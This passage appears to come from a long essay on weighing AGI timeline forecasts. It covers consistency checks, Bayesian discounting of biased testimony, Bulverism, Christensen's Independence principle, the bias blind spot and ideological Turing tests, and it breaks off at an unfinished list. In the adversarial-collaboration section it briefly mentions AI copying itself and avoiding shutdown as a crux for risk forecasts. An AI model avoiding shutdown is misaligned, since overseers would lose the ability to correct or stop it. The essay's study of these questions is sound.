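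A forecaster should also be able to say what would change their mind. Someone who expects an automated coder by 2029 might say they would move to a later date if AI companies were still hiring just as many programmers at the end of 2027. The possible changes have to balance. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2032, and says this would rise to 60% if an AI completed a month-long software project unaided next year, which they think is 30% likely. If *x* is their probability of AGI by 2032 in the case where no AI manages the project, then

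$$0.40=0.30\times0.60+0.70\,x$$

So *x* is about 31%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a success but keep it at 40% after a failure is inconsistent. Even a consistent answer may be rehearsed, or may name an event so unlikely that the forecaster will never have to change their mind. It's better to see whether they have changed their mind before, as Lifland did when two benchmark results surprised him.

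It also helps to ask which assumption makes the biggest difference to the date. Some years ago, people argued that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers had reached the computing power of an insect's brain. They inferred that human-level AI would arrive with human-level computing power, perhaps quite soon. The argument depends on knowing what counts as insect-level intelligence. Nick Bostrom had written in 1998, perhaps partly as a joke, that AI reached roughly that level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had called the best machines of his own time insectlike. If people could compare such different machines to insects, the comparison was too vague to support a date, though a careful test of AI against real insects would be better evidence.

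A forecaster can know which assumption is crucial and still get it wrong. Cotra warned about algorithmic progress, but her estimate was inaccurate, and someone who has only read a summary of her model could repeat the warning.

Listeners can also check whether a forecaster gives the same answer on different days. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the clinicians were so inconsistent.

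One could check an AI timeline by asking a forecaster for the year by which AGI is 50% likely, and a few weeks later asking for the chance of AGI by 2040. The answers should be consistent. If the forecaster says 2029 after visiting an AI company and 2045 after lunch with an economist, they should be able to name what they learned in between. Otherwise they are probably repeating whoever they spoke to last. But a stubborn person can also pass this test, just as Kahneman stayed confident in his assessments despite the evidence against them.

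The range of dates should also be as wide as the forecaster's model warrants. Extending METR's trend from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 gives a date around May 2027 with Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half and a doubling time of 89 days. It gives late 2031 with Lifland's requirement of ten years and a doubling time of 196 days. The choice of requirement and doubling time therefore moves the date by four and a half years, before allowing for a change in the trend or for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Someone who relies on this calculation and is almost certain of 2028 is more confident than the calculation justifies.

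Anyone can forecast AGI "between 2027 and 2100" without understanding the subject. A wide range is more informative if the forecaster can explain which assumptions imply AGI in 2028 and which imply a delay until 2050.

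## When it is fair to discount a forecast as biased

People on both sides of the timelines dispute attribute their opponents' forecasts to bias. Those who expect AGI to take decades point out that AI companies profit when people think it is close. Those who expect it within a few years suspect that their critics can't imagine so much change. Either explanation may be true of a particular person, but neither shows when AGI will arrive.

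In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis criticized the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and going straight to why they believe it. He called it *Bulverism*, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his mother answer his father's claim about triangles with "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis gave the example of doing his accounts and finding that he had a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspected wishful thinking would learn nothing by studying his state of mind, and would have to check the sums. If the sums were wrong, his wishes might help to explain the mistake.

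Many arguments about AI can be checked, like Lewis's accounts. If an Anthropic employee says that growing from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, you can do the calculation yourself, and the employee's shares in the company don't affect the answer. A motive can still affect which arguments you hear. A company might announce the three benchmarks on which its model did best and leave out ten others. The omission doesn't make the three results less accurate, but it is a reason to look for the other ten.

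Suppose the employee says that an unreleased model can complete month-long research projects unaided, but won't give details. You can't check the claim, so it matters why they might make it.

### How much a motive weakens someone's word

Suppose you gave this claim a 20% chance beforehand, which is odds of 1 to 4. To update, multiply the odds by how much likelier the employee would be to say it if it were true than if it were false. An enthusiastic employee might say it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The new odds are

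$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}=0.375$$

and the probability is 0.375/1.375, or 27%. The table compares this with a more careful employee and with one who would say it whatever the facts. It assumes that anyone who doesn't make the claim denies it.

| Employee | Says it if true | Says it if false | Your estimate if they say it | Your estimate if they deny it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% | 11% |
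| Enthusiastic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Says it regardless | 1 | 1 | 20% | never happens |

A motive can make someone's claim worthless as evidence, but a listener who gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand should then stay at 20%. A listener who drops to 5% because the speaker is obviously biased is treating bias as evidence that the claim is false. An enthusiast's denial is also more informative than a careful employee's, because enthusiasts rarely deny such things.

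Now suppose three careful employees tell you the same thing. If each found out separately, the odds triple three times, and you should be 87% sure. But if two of them repeat whatever the first one says, the chance of hearing it from all three is 0.6 if it's true and 0.2 if it's false, the same as for the first one alone, so the estimate stays at 43%.

Repetition adds evidence only if people check a claim before repeating it. If a colleague would pass on 90% of true claims but only half of false ones, hearing the colleague repeat a claim raises the estimated probability that it is true from 43% to 57%. With news about AI, it's often hard to tell whether a dozen articles rest on a dozen sources or on one remark.

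### Charges against people who expect AGI soon

The most familiar accusation of bias is that a forecaster has a commercial interest. Executives have named dates that were too early, as Amodei did for AI writing code and the heads of self-driving car companies did for driverless cars. But the accusation applies only to people with something to sell. Commercial interest can't explain why thousands of AI researchers, many of them academics, gave much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, or why the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts rather than AI products, expects AGI so soon.

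Selection into the field could skew the average forecast even among researchers with no product to sell. Suppose 300 students study the same evidence, and a third of them guess that AGI will arrive in 2040, a third 2060 and a third 2080. Those who expect it sooner find the subject more exciting, so 60 of the first group become AI researchers, along with 30 of the second and 10 of the third. The researchers' average forecast is 2050, ten years earlier than the average for all the students, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

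AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* looks for this pattern in published predictions made since 2000. The median date for human-level AI was 2033 among people working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala had found little difference between experts and amateurs, but they didn't separate AGI researchers from the rest of the field. The predictions were made over a period of at least twelve years, and someone had to convert vague statements into dates, so the exact gaps between groups aren't reliable.

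AI Impacts points out that such gaps could come from bias or from one group having better information, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Someone who had assumed bias and moved the AGI researchers' 2033 towards 2051 would have ended up further from Metaculus's current forecast, though Metaculus users may be self-selected in the same way.

Surveys add another selection effect, because people who find the subject silly may not answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports an older survey, describes a conference speaker who refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers picked 28 people who hadn't answered and pressed them by email. Three then responded, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group. That is mild evidence against this selection effect, but the other 25 still didn't answer, and they may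 have been the doubters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

Researchers might also be too optimistic about their own work, as Kahneman's textbook team was. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) supports this with two conflicting kinds of survey answer. Experts put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, but when asked how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, most said only 5 or 10% of the way, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take 180 to 380 years.

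The planning fallacy was one of nine explanations that Grace considered. Another was that a few fast-growing subfields would produce human-level AI on their own. Language models have since taken over tasks from many subfields, which makes this explanation look more plausible than it did in 2015. Correcting for the planning fallacy by trusting the slower answer would probably have made a forecast worse.

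Herding is harder to test. Some people in AI safety think belief in short timelines spreads through their community partly by fear, and that it's difficult to discuss the date calmly with someone who expects to die soon. Forecasters do influence one another, but not always towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo chose a slower value for one of his model's inputs partly because two colleagues thought he should. Herding mainly makes people agree more than their separate evidence warrants, so it's a better reason to widen a range of dates than to move it later.

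Critics also suspect that short-timeline forecasters are drawn to dramatic stories. Garfinkel made this charge against Yudkowsky, though he hand-picked his examples. The newspapers that overstated the confidence of the *AI 2027* forecast seem to have been at least as drawn to such stories as its authors were.

### Charges against people who expect a long wait

The superforecasters of 2022 gave low probabilities to AI results that soon happened. Attachment to the status quo would explain this, but they were also far too optimistic about carbon capture, a mistake that people who couldn't imagine change wouldn't have made. They may just not have known about recent AI results, as Steinhardt suggested.

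A professional stake could also lead someone to forecast later dates. A researcher who has spent thirty years on a different approach to AI has a reason to hope that the current one will fail. Yudkowsky describes a related temptation in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Someone who can juggle two balls but not three can admit to being a poor juggler, or can protect their standing by claiming that nobody can juggle three.

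There is little evidence of how much a stake in the outcome affects people's forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, found that preferences about when to build AGI varied by occupation, but this doesn't show whether those preferences affect their forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents, but the answers don't show which group is biased, if either is.

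The evidence that people are afraid of looking foolish is slightly better. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed AI research and policy experts about computers with conscious experience. They gave a median chance of 50% that these would exist by 2040, but on average they guessed that their group's median would be 32%. People may hide their short timelines, so each expert thinks fewer colleagues share them. The survey may instead have attracted unusually enthusiastic people who didn't realise how unusual they were, or each expert may have believed they had special insight. If people are hiding short timelines, published opinion is too cautious, whereas if the survey attracted enthusiasts, its forecasts are too bold.

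### Statements that cost the speaker something

If people at AI companies talk about powerful AI only to raise money, we would expect them to avoid saying things that are bad for business. In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model after internal safety tests. Earlier in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company vested.

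Sceptics answer that even these statements can serve a company. A company that warns its product might endanger humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. A rich company may be able to meet strict rules more easily than a small competitor, and a slowdown that binds everyone lets the leaders stay ahead. Amodei's essay partly fits this account, because Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. In February, Semafor had reported that the company was dropping its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

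Some speakers give up more than others. Writing an essay requires little sacrifice, while giving up a product launch can cost a company a great deal of revenue, though fear of lawsuits might also lead it to do so. The sceptics' answer is least convincing in the case of Coxon, who gave up his own money and no longer had a company to promote. But he is one person, and the employees who resign over the danger will naturally be the most worried.

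A sceptic who dismisses AI companies' boasts and warnings as hype should not treat them as evidence that AGI is further away. If companies would say these things whether or not they were true, their statements give us no reason to expect AGI either sooner or later than we otherwise would.

When people make a statement at personal sacrifice, this mainly shows that they believe it. Someone can sincerely give up a fortune over a mistaken forecast, so sincerity is evidence against commercial bias but not against selection or herding. These warnings were also about the danger and pace of AI development, and a person can want AI companies to slow down while thinking AGI is fifteen years away.

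### Judging a forecaster apart from the dispute

It is easy, but unfair, to decide that a forecaster who expects AGI in 2029 must be biased just because you disagree with that date. The philosopher David Christensen proposes a rule against this, which he calls *Independence*, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). Under this rule, you should set aside the reasoning that led to your own opinion when you judge the credentials of someone else's. Defenders of the equal-weight view usually rely on some rule of this kind.

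The rule still lets you stay confident in some disagreements. If you and a friend work out your shares of a restaurant bill in your heads, and you get $43 while she gets $45, you should become much less sure of your answer. But if you had both checked repeatedly with pencil and calculator, Christensen agrees that you could stay confident. Two people who check that carefully almost never disagree, so one of you is probably joking, drunk or only pretending to check, and you can rule these out more easily for yourself than for her. As with Elga's $280 dinner, you could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill.

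Forecasting AI timelines is much more like the mental arithmetic example. Careful people often reach different dates, so an unusual date doesn't show that something is wrong with the person who gave it.

Independence can seem to protect absurd views. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis's face appeared in his waffle and told him that nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes almost everything you believe, so once you set those beliefs aside, you have nothing left to show that you are more reliable than he is. If you had to move towards the view of anyone you couldn't show to be less reliable than you, you would have to take him seriously.

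Christensen replies that you should move towards someone's view only as far as you have independent reason to think they are reliable. You have almost no such reason for the man in the hat, but you have much more for most AI forecasters, even those whose predicted dates sound ridiculous, because they have made short-run predictions that you can score and published work that other people have checked.

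You may also be tempted to think a forecaster is deranged if they disagree with you about everything. Christensen compares this to owning an almanac that is right 98% of the time. Of the other almanacs, 99% are just as good, but 1% are right only 1% of the time. Suppose you look up a yes-or-no question in your almanac and a stranger's. If they disagree, the chance that yours is right falls to 60%. If they also disagree on a second, unrelated question, the stranger probably has one of the bad almanacs, and the chance that your first answer is right rises to 93%.

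This reasoning rarely works for AI, because the disagreements are related. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure very little will disagree with you about time horizons, automated coders and AGI, all for the same reason. You also have to be sure that your own beliefs don't come from an unreliable source.

Other philosophers think Independence is too strict. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, gives the example of a postal worker who believes that Adams lives at your address because Adams still gets letters there. You know that only you and your roommate live there. Under Independence, you can say that you have more evidence than the postal worker, but you can't cite the evidence itself. Lord finds this bizarre, and he seems right. If someone's AI timeline relies on last year's time horizons, you should be able to point to this year's.

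*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers more counterexamples and a revised principle that avoids them. Christensen (2020), in *Formulating Independence*, says that existing versions of the principle tend to be vague and that a precise one is hard to state. A rough version is enough for judging AI forecasters. The test is whether you would still distrust someone for their job, friends or tone if they had given the date you favour.

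### Seeing bias in other people

Most people find it hard to judge their own biases honestly. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves 5.3 on average and the average American 6.8. Another group of students rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, though by a smaller margin.

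However, the students rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to faults they eventually notice, and a missed deadline is hard to overlook. The dates forecast for AGI are still some years away, so forecasters can go a long time without noticing this kind of mistake.

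Explaining a bias to people does little to make them see it in themselves. In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

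A third experiment came closer to an argument between two people. Pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the successful student thought the test was more valid than the other student did. Students in those pairs thought their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion more (4.3 out of 7) than their own score had influenced their own (3.6). Similarly, someone whose side has just won a bet on a benchmark may attribute the losers' dislike of the benchmark to their loss more readily than they attribute their own approval of it to winning.

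The samples were small and mostly from one university, but the pattern isn't limited to students. Carnegie Mellon University reported that in later research by its staff, only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person.

Pronin (2007) traces the blind spot partly to introspection. People look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works without their noticing. They also assume that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. Christensen compares the first problem to a drug trial in which you have an even chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra but leaves them feeling clear-headed. If you were solving an algebra problem, you would have to take that chance into account, though a bystander would not. Feeling clear-headed shouldn't reassure you, because you would feel that way even if you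 had taken the pill.

None of this shows that a charge of bias is false, since people can judge others' biases correctly while missing their own. But earlier research that Pronin and colleagues cite found that people exaggerate the biases of others, so an intuitive correction for someone else's bias will probably be too large.

Yudkowsky argues against modesty and attributes its popularity partly to anxiety about status. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he suggests that people stick to what is normal for their reference class because they fear failing in public. He also thinks others feel an urge to slap down anyone who claims more importance than they already have. This charge is of the same kind as the claim that people with short timelines love drama. Yudkowsky follows Lewis's order by giving his arguments against modesty before explaining its popularity, and he warns against spending much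 time on such psychologising.

His evidence is mostly his own impressions, such as his sense that about 90% of the advice he gives in person is to be less underconfident. One reader argued the opposite, that everyone has an incentive to trust their own judgement too much because companies hire confident people and followers choose confident leaders. Both pressures probably exist, and neither helps Adam decide whether to lower his 80% for the oak.

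### What a fair discount needs

Yudkowsky also quotes the psychologists Bodenhausen, Macrae and Hugenberg, who warn that people correcting for a bias need an accurate idea of its direction and extent, or they may correct too little, too much or the wrong way. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about gut-feel corrections. Lifland's discount for selection in 2021 had a direction but no measured size.

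A fair discount therefore needs a more specific reason than "AI people are biased". For example, a self-assessment of *AI 2027* found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. This is evidence of an error with a known direction and a rough size. If the scenario put some milestone three years away, dividing by 0.65 moves it to 4.6 years. Using the other two averages of the same results, 75% and 84%, gives 4.0 and 3.6 years. The correction is about 7 to 19 months, far too little to turn a forecast of 2029 into one of 2050.

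Even this discount has limits, because it rests on a single year and applies to the original scenario. The authors have since revised their model, so anyone who stretches their newer dates by the same amount may be correcting for an error that the revision already fixed.

When nobody knows the size of a bias, as with selection into the field, it makes more sense to widen the range of dates than to shift the forecast by a guessed number of years. If a suspected bias, such as commercial interest, only makes someone's word less reliable, it isn't a reason to discount arguments that other people have checked.

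People have to treat forecasts from their own side the same way. Someone who moves the *AI 2027* dates later because of the results for 2025 should also move the superforecasters' dates earlier because of their errors about AI in the Persuasion Tournament. It helps to choose a rule first, such as adjusting each group's forecasts for its errors on resolved questions, and to apply it to every group before seeing how the dates change.

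## The ideological Turing test and what passing it shows

People can apply the same discounts to every group of forecasters and still not know why any group believes its own forecast. The ideological Turing test checks whether they understand those reasons by having them try to pass for someone on the other side, much as a computer in an ordinary Turing test tries to pass for a human.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives believe, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suspected the reverse was true among social scientists from leading universities, because they study Krugman's kind of economics for their degrees and meet libertarian arguments only in their spare time.

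Bryan Caplan offered to bet that he could pass as a liberal better than Paul Krugman could pass as a libertarian. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. Whoever fooled more voters would win. Voters who couldn't tell the difference would pick the impostor about one time in six.

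The judges have to share the view the impostor is imitating. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a liberal posing as a conservative could probably fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. Caplan also wanted to compare people in the same field, since a novelist's failure to explain Keynesian economics shows very little about novelists' politics.

Caplan thought the test could even help show who is right. He counted it as evidence against a view if people who could explain it correctly still rejected it, and as evidence for the view if nearly everyone who understood it accepted it. This inference is risky for AI timelines, because people who find an argument convincing are also more likely to study it until they can explain it well. Even if most people who can explain the case for AGI by 2030 in detail believe it, this selection effect alone may be the reason.

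*Steelmanning* means building the strongest case you can for a view, whether or not anyone holds it. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* describes the two exercises as similarly motivated, but an argument can succeed as a steelman and fail the test. Suppose a sceptic decides that the best argument for AGI arriving soon is Hanson's pattern of growth modes, and then refutes it. Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't depend on growth modes, so the sceptic hasn't answered him, and someone who used that argument while posing as Kokotajlo would soon be caught. The test is a better way to find out what your opponents think, though steelmanning is more useful for working out when AGI will arrive.

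### What happens when people try it

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes one of the first attempts, in which its libertarian writer tried to argue like a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, but they already knew he was a libertarian, so they were looking for mistakes.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a much larger version. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of the arguments over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them.

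The researchers used two pass marks. An imitation met the relative mark if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with the average genuine reason. It met the absolute mark if they chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

| Writers imitating their opponents | Passed, relative mark | Passed, absolute mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| For vaccines | 54% | 49% |
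| Against vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Brexit Leavers | 64% | 46% |
| Brexit Remainers | 66% | 44% |

Non-vegans gave middling marks to everything they read, averaging 4.46 out of 7 for the vegans' imitations and 4.49 for genuine reasons from other non-vegans, so the 32% may exaggerate how much worse vegans are at this than non-vegans. Something similar could happen with timelines, because people who expect AGI to take decades have many different reasons, and one of them might reject a description that another would accept. A low mark is therefore hard to interpret unless the judges have also marked some genuine answers.

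This version was fairly easy to pass because the raters never had to guess who was pretending to hold a view, and the researchers had rewritten every reason in the first person and removed the insults. For example, one writer had called opponents of the vaccine idiots who expect to become magnetic, and the raters saw this as a first-person statement about expecting to become magnetic, without the word "idiots".

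Brand and colleagues predicted that people who spent more time reading about the topic, or arguing about it with opponents, would do better. They found no sign of this, and vegans and non-vegans who did more of either scored lower on the absolute mark. People who passed were less likely to think their opponents ignorant or immoral, but the difference was often small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

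Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study closer to Caplan's idea, because the judges had to spot the impostors. In 2019 the researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with the party assigned at random. Another 746 people each read 16 of these statements and earned a bonus for correctly sorting the real from the fake. They did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. More confident judges weren't more accurate, and committed partisans could imitate the other side as well as moderates could.

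One computer model sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes did differ from the real ones. But the judges couldn't ask questions. One reader objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't much harder. Experimental History mentions research by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, so even short tests aren't always easy.

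In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) used the test to try to reduce hostility rather than to measure understanding. Their 203 participants defended either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing.

Most people have heard the standard arguments about Brexit or the Republican Party many times and can repeat them. Far fewer have heard a full argument for AGI by 2030. To imitate someone who expects AGI by then, a person would also have to explain why the evidence supports that date instead of one twenty years later.

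### Two people who couldn't quite pass

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) shows how hard the test can be to pass. It is a long written exchange between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worry about AI and want AGI research to stop. Demski thought there was about a 60% chance that by 2030 there would be AGI, meaning AI that can improve itself and surpass people at nearly everything. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by then. He could have understood an estimate of 15%, but he couldn't see how anyone reached 60%.

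He began by reconstructing the argument that he thought people with short timelines were making:

1. AI systems keep succeeding at new kinds of task.
2. They may still do much worse on tasks that are truly novel or creative.
3. Current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because of the pattern in step 1.

Benson-Tilsen thought this summary was probably too charitable. He suspected that many people with short timelines simply deny any difference between novel and familiar tasks, which he called a more "idiotic" position, though he didn't attribute it to Demski. If he was right about them, his summary would have failed an ideological Turing test, even though it was a good steelman of their view.

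He also noticed that step 3 needs a further assumption and suggested three candidates. Perhaps AI systems have been getting gradually more creative and will continue to. Perhaps they don't need to be creative, because they can help human researchers find the missing ideas. Or perhaps they are already fully creative.

Demski replied that his main two answers were on the list. He thought current language models were slightly creative and would improve. He also thought that AI could speed up research without much creativity, by doing the programming and by combining ideas that researchers have already published but nobody has had time to try together. He gave other reasons that weren't in the reconstruction:

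- AI companies had changed their methods twice when the old ones began to run out, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason through problems with checkable answers.
- Small models had learned language about as well as GPT-2 from roughly the amount of text that a person encounters, so the need for enormous amounts of data might not be permanent.
- Spending on computing power was growing too fast to continue past about 2030. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, he thought its chance of arriving in any later year would drop sharply.

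He also admitted that his timeline had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. He hoped the exchange would show whether he could defend his view or would change it again.

The two agreed about much of the evidence. Demski had found that a language model could teach him category theory, a branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook could, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unfamiliar way. He thought larger models or better training would probably fix this, though he admitted he hadn't tried the same conversation with the newer reasoning models.

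Benson-Tilsen thought the mistakes showed that important ideas were still missing. He compared Demski's argument to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented engines. He thought that language models had improved quickly by absorbing what people had already written, and that success at familiar tasks gave little reason to expect success at novel ones. Demski replied that sceptics can always redefine creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

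Neither man posed as the other and nobody voted, so the transcript is the only evidence of how well they would have done. Benson-Tilsen twice said that he couldn't pass. That seems a little harsh, since he had listed both of Demski's main assumptions before Demski stated them. He had also guessed that Demski's yearly probability would fall after about five years, but he didn't know why. He could name the parts of the argument but couldn't get from them to 60%, or even to 30%, which is a serious gap in a dispute about probabilities.

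Demski came somewhat closer. He described Benson-Tilsen's worries about novelty accurately, agreed with several of them, and gave up one of his own early arguments in response. But he compared their dispute to watching water rise behind a dam, and imagined Benson-Tilsen answering mainly that it would be a big coincidence if the dam overflowed soon. Benson-Tilsen rewrote his part to say that the water had risen because somebody had opened another dam upstream, which was now fully open. Demski's version had left out this point, which was Benson-Tilsen's main reason for expecting the rise to slow. Demski also described him as thinking that language models have no flexible intelligence at all, and Benson-Tilsen answered that they have a tiny amount.

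By the end, Demski had moved from about 50% to about 30%. His main reason was that AGI before 2030 would need either enough progress from scaling alone or just one or two more big changes in method. But he had also just spent weeks arguing with Benson-Tilsen, so we would expect this change given his earlier admission. Someone could tell the two explanations apart by asking him again after a few weeks with Kokotajlo.

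### Eight weeks of trying to understand each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its Persuasion Tournament by giving two opposing groups much more time and help. The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, came out in 2024. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises what happened.

The 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism community referred most of them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and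 in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The institute found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The groups did this openly instead of posing as opponents, so their task was easier than Caplan's. Still, the result makes it hard to blame their disagreement on ignorance of the other side's case.

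| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but not only because of the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

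The last two rows are timeline forecasts. The groups almost agreed on how likely very capable AI was this century, but their forecasts for when AI would become the main force in the world differed by 405 years. Someone who knew only their forecasts for very capable AI would have missed most of the disagreement.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effect, which people often argue about, weren't strong cruxes. Many of the questions that were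 most informative for one group gave the other little information.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may mean that people follow their friends, though the researchers think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence.

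### Why failing says more than passing

Someone who can't state the other side's case shouldn't explain it away as bias, which would be Bulverism. If Benson-Tilsen had decided that Demski's 60% came from fear or from too many conversations with Kokotajlo, he would have been explaining a belief whose reasons he admitted he couldn't reproduce. Those conversations did influence Demski, as he had said himself, but he also had an argument about computing power that needed an answer.

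Failing the test doesn't show that the other side is right. Its members may have explained themselves badly, or may not have a complete argument to explain. Benson-Tilsen complained that people with short timelines kept offering him facts without saying how these led to their probabilities. One way to check is to ask people with short timelines whether they recognise each other's reasons. If they don't, the failure may not be the opponent's fault.

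Passing the test shows only that you understand the other side's case. The participants in the institute's project understood one another and still gave probabilities of catastrophe that differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so at least one group understood the correct view and rejected it. But passing makes a later charge of bias more credible, because you can say which of the other side's reasons fails and why you think they didn't notice.

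A skilled mimic might pass without understanding anything, and many people evidently can when they have to write only 100 words. To compare a short written statement with an hour of questions, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone understands the opposing case. The pass rates here are invented.

| Test | People who understand and pass | Mimics who pass | Chance of understanding after a pass | After a fail |
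|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| An hour of questions | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The short test is still worth taking because failing it is as bad a sign as failing the long one, although passing it hardly changes the estimate. Follow-up questions help because a mimic who has memorised the usual arguments must also say how a believer would interpret a new benchmark result.

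Another objection is that nobody has time to do this for every odd claim. One of Caplan's readers argued that if someone shows you a proof that one equals five, you don't have to find the line where they divided by zero. Another replied that he had once dismissed conservatives and libertarians for the same reason, and changed his mind when he looked at their arguments. The first reader is right about the time required. Eighty hours is too long to spend on most disagreements, and you can reasonably ignore a claim when you have independent evidence that its source is unreliable. But ignoring a forecast is different from calling the forecaster biased. You can say you haven't looked into a forecast without doing any research, and saying so leaves open the possibility that the forecaster has a good reason.

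It is harder to answer people who say their view rests on skill or experience they can't put into words. The nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies would have given a poor account of their reasons at first, and a doctor who repeated that account would have learned little. Benson-Tilsen made a similar claim about creativity. He said his descriptions were only hints, based on the many times he had watched himself and others think through hard problems, and he wanted Demski to recall similar experiences of his own.

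One can test this kind of understanding with cases instead of statements. A doctor who understands the nurse should be able to predict which babies will worry her, even if neither can say why. Likewise, Demski could look at ten new AI results and predict which ones Benson-Tilsen would consider creative. The accuracy of his predictions would show whether he understood Benson-Tilsen, but not whether either of them was right.

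### A short version for timelines

Two people who disagree about timelines could each spend half an hour answering these questions as the other would:

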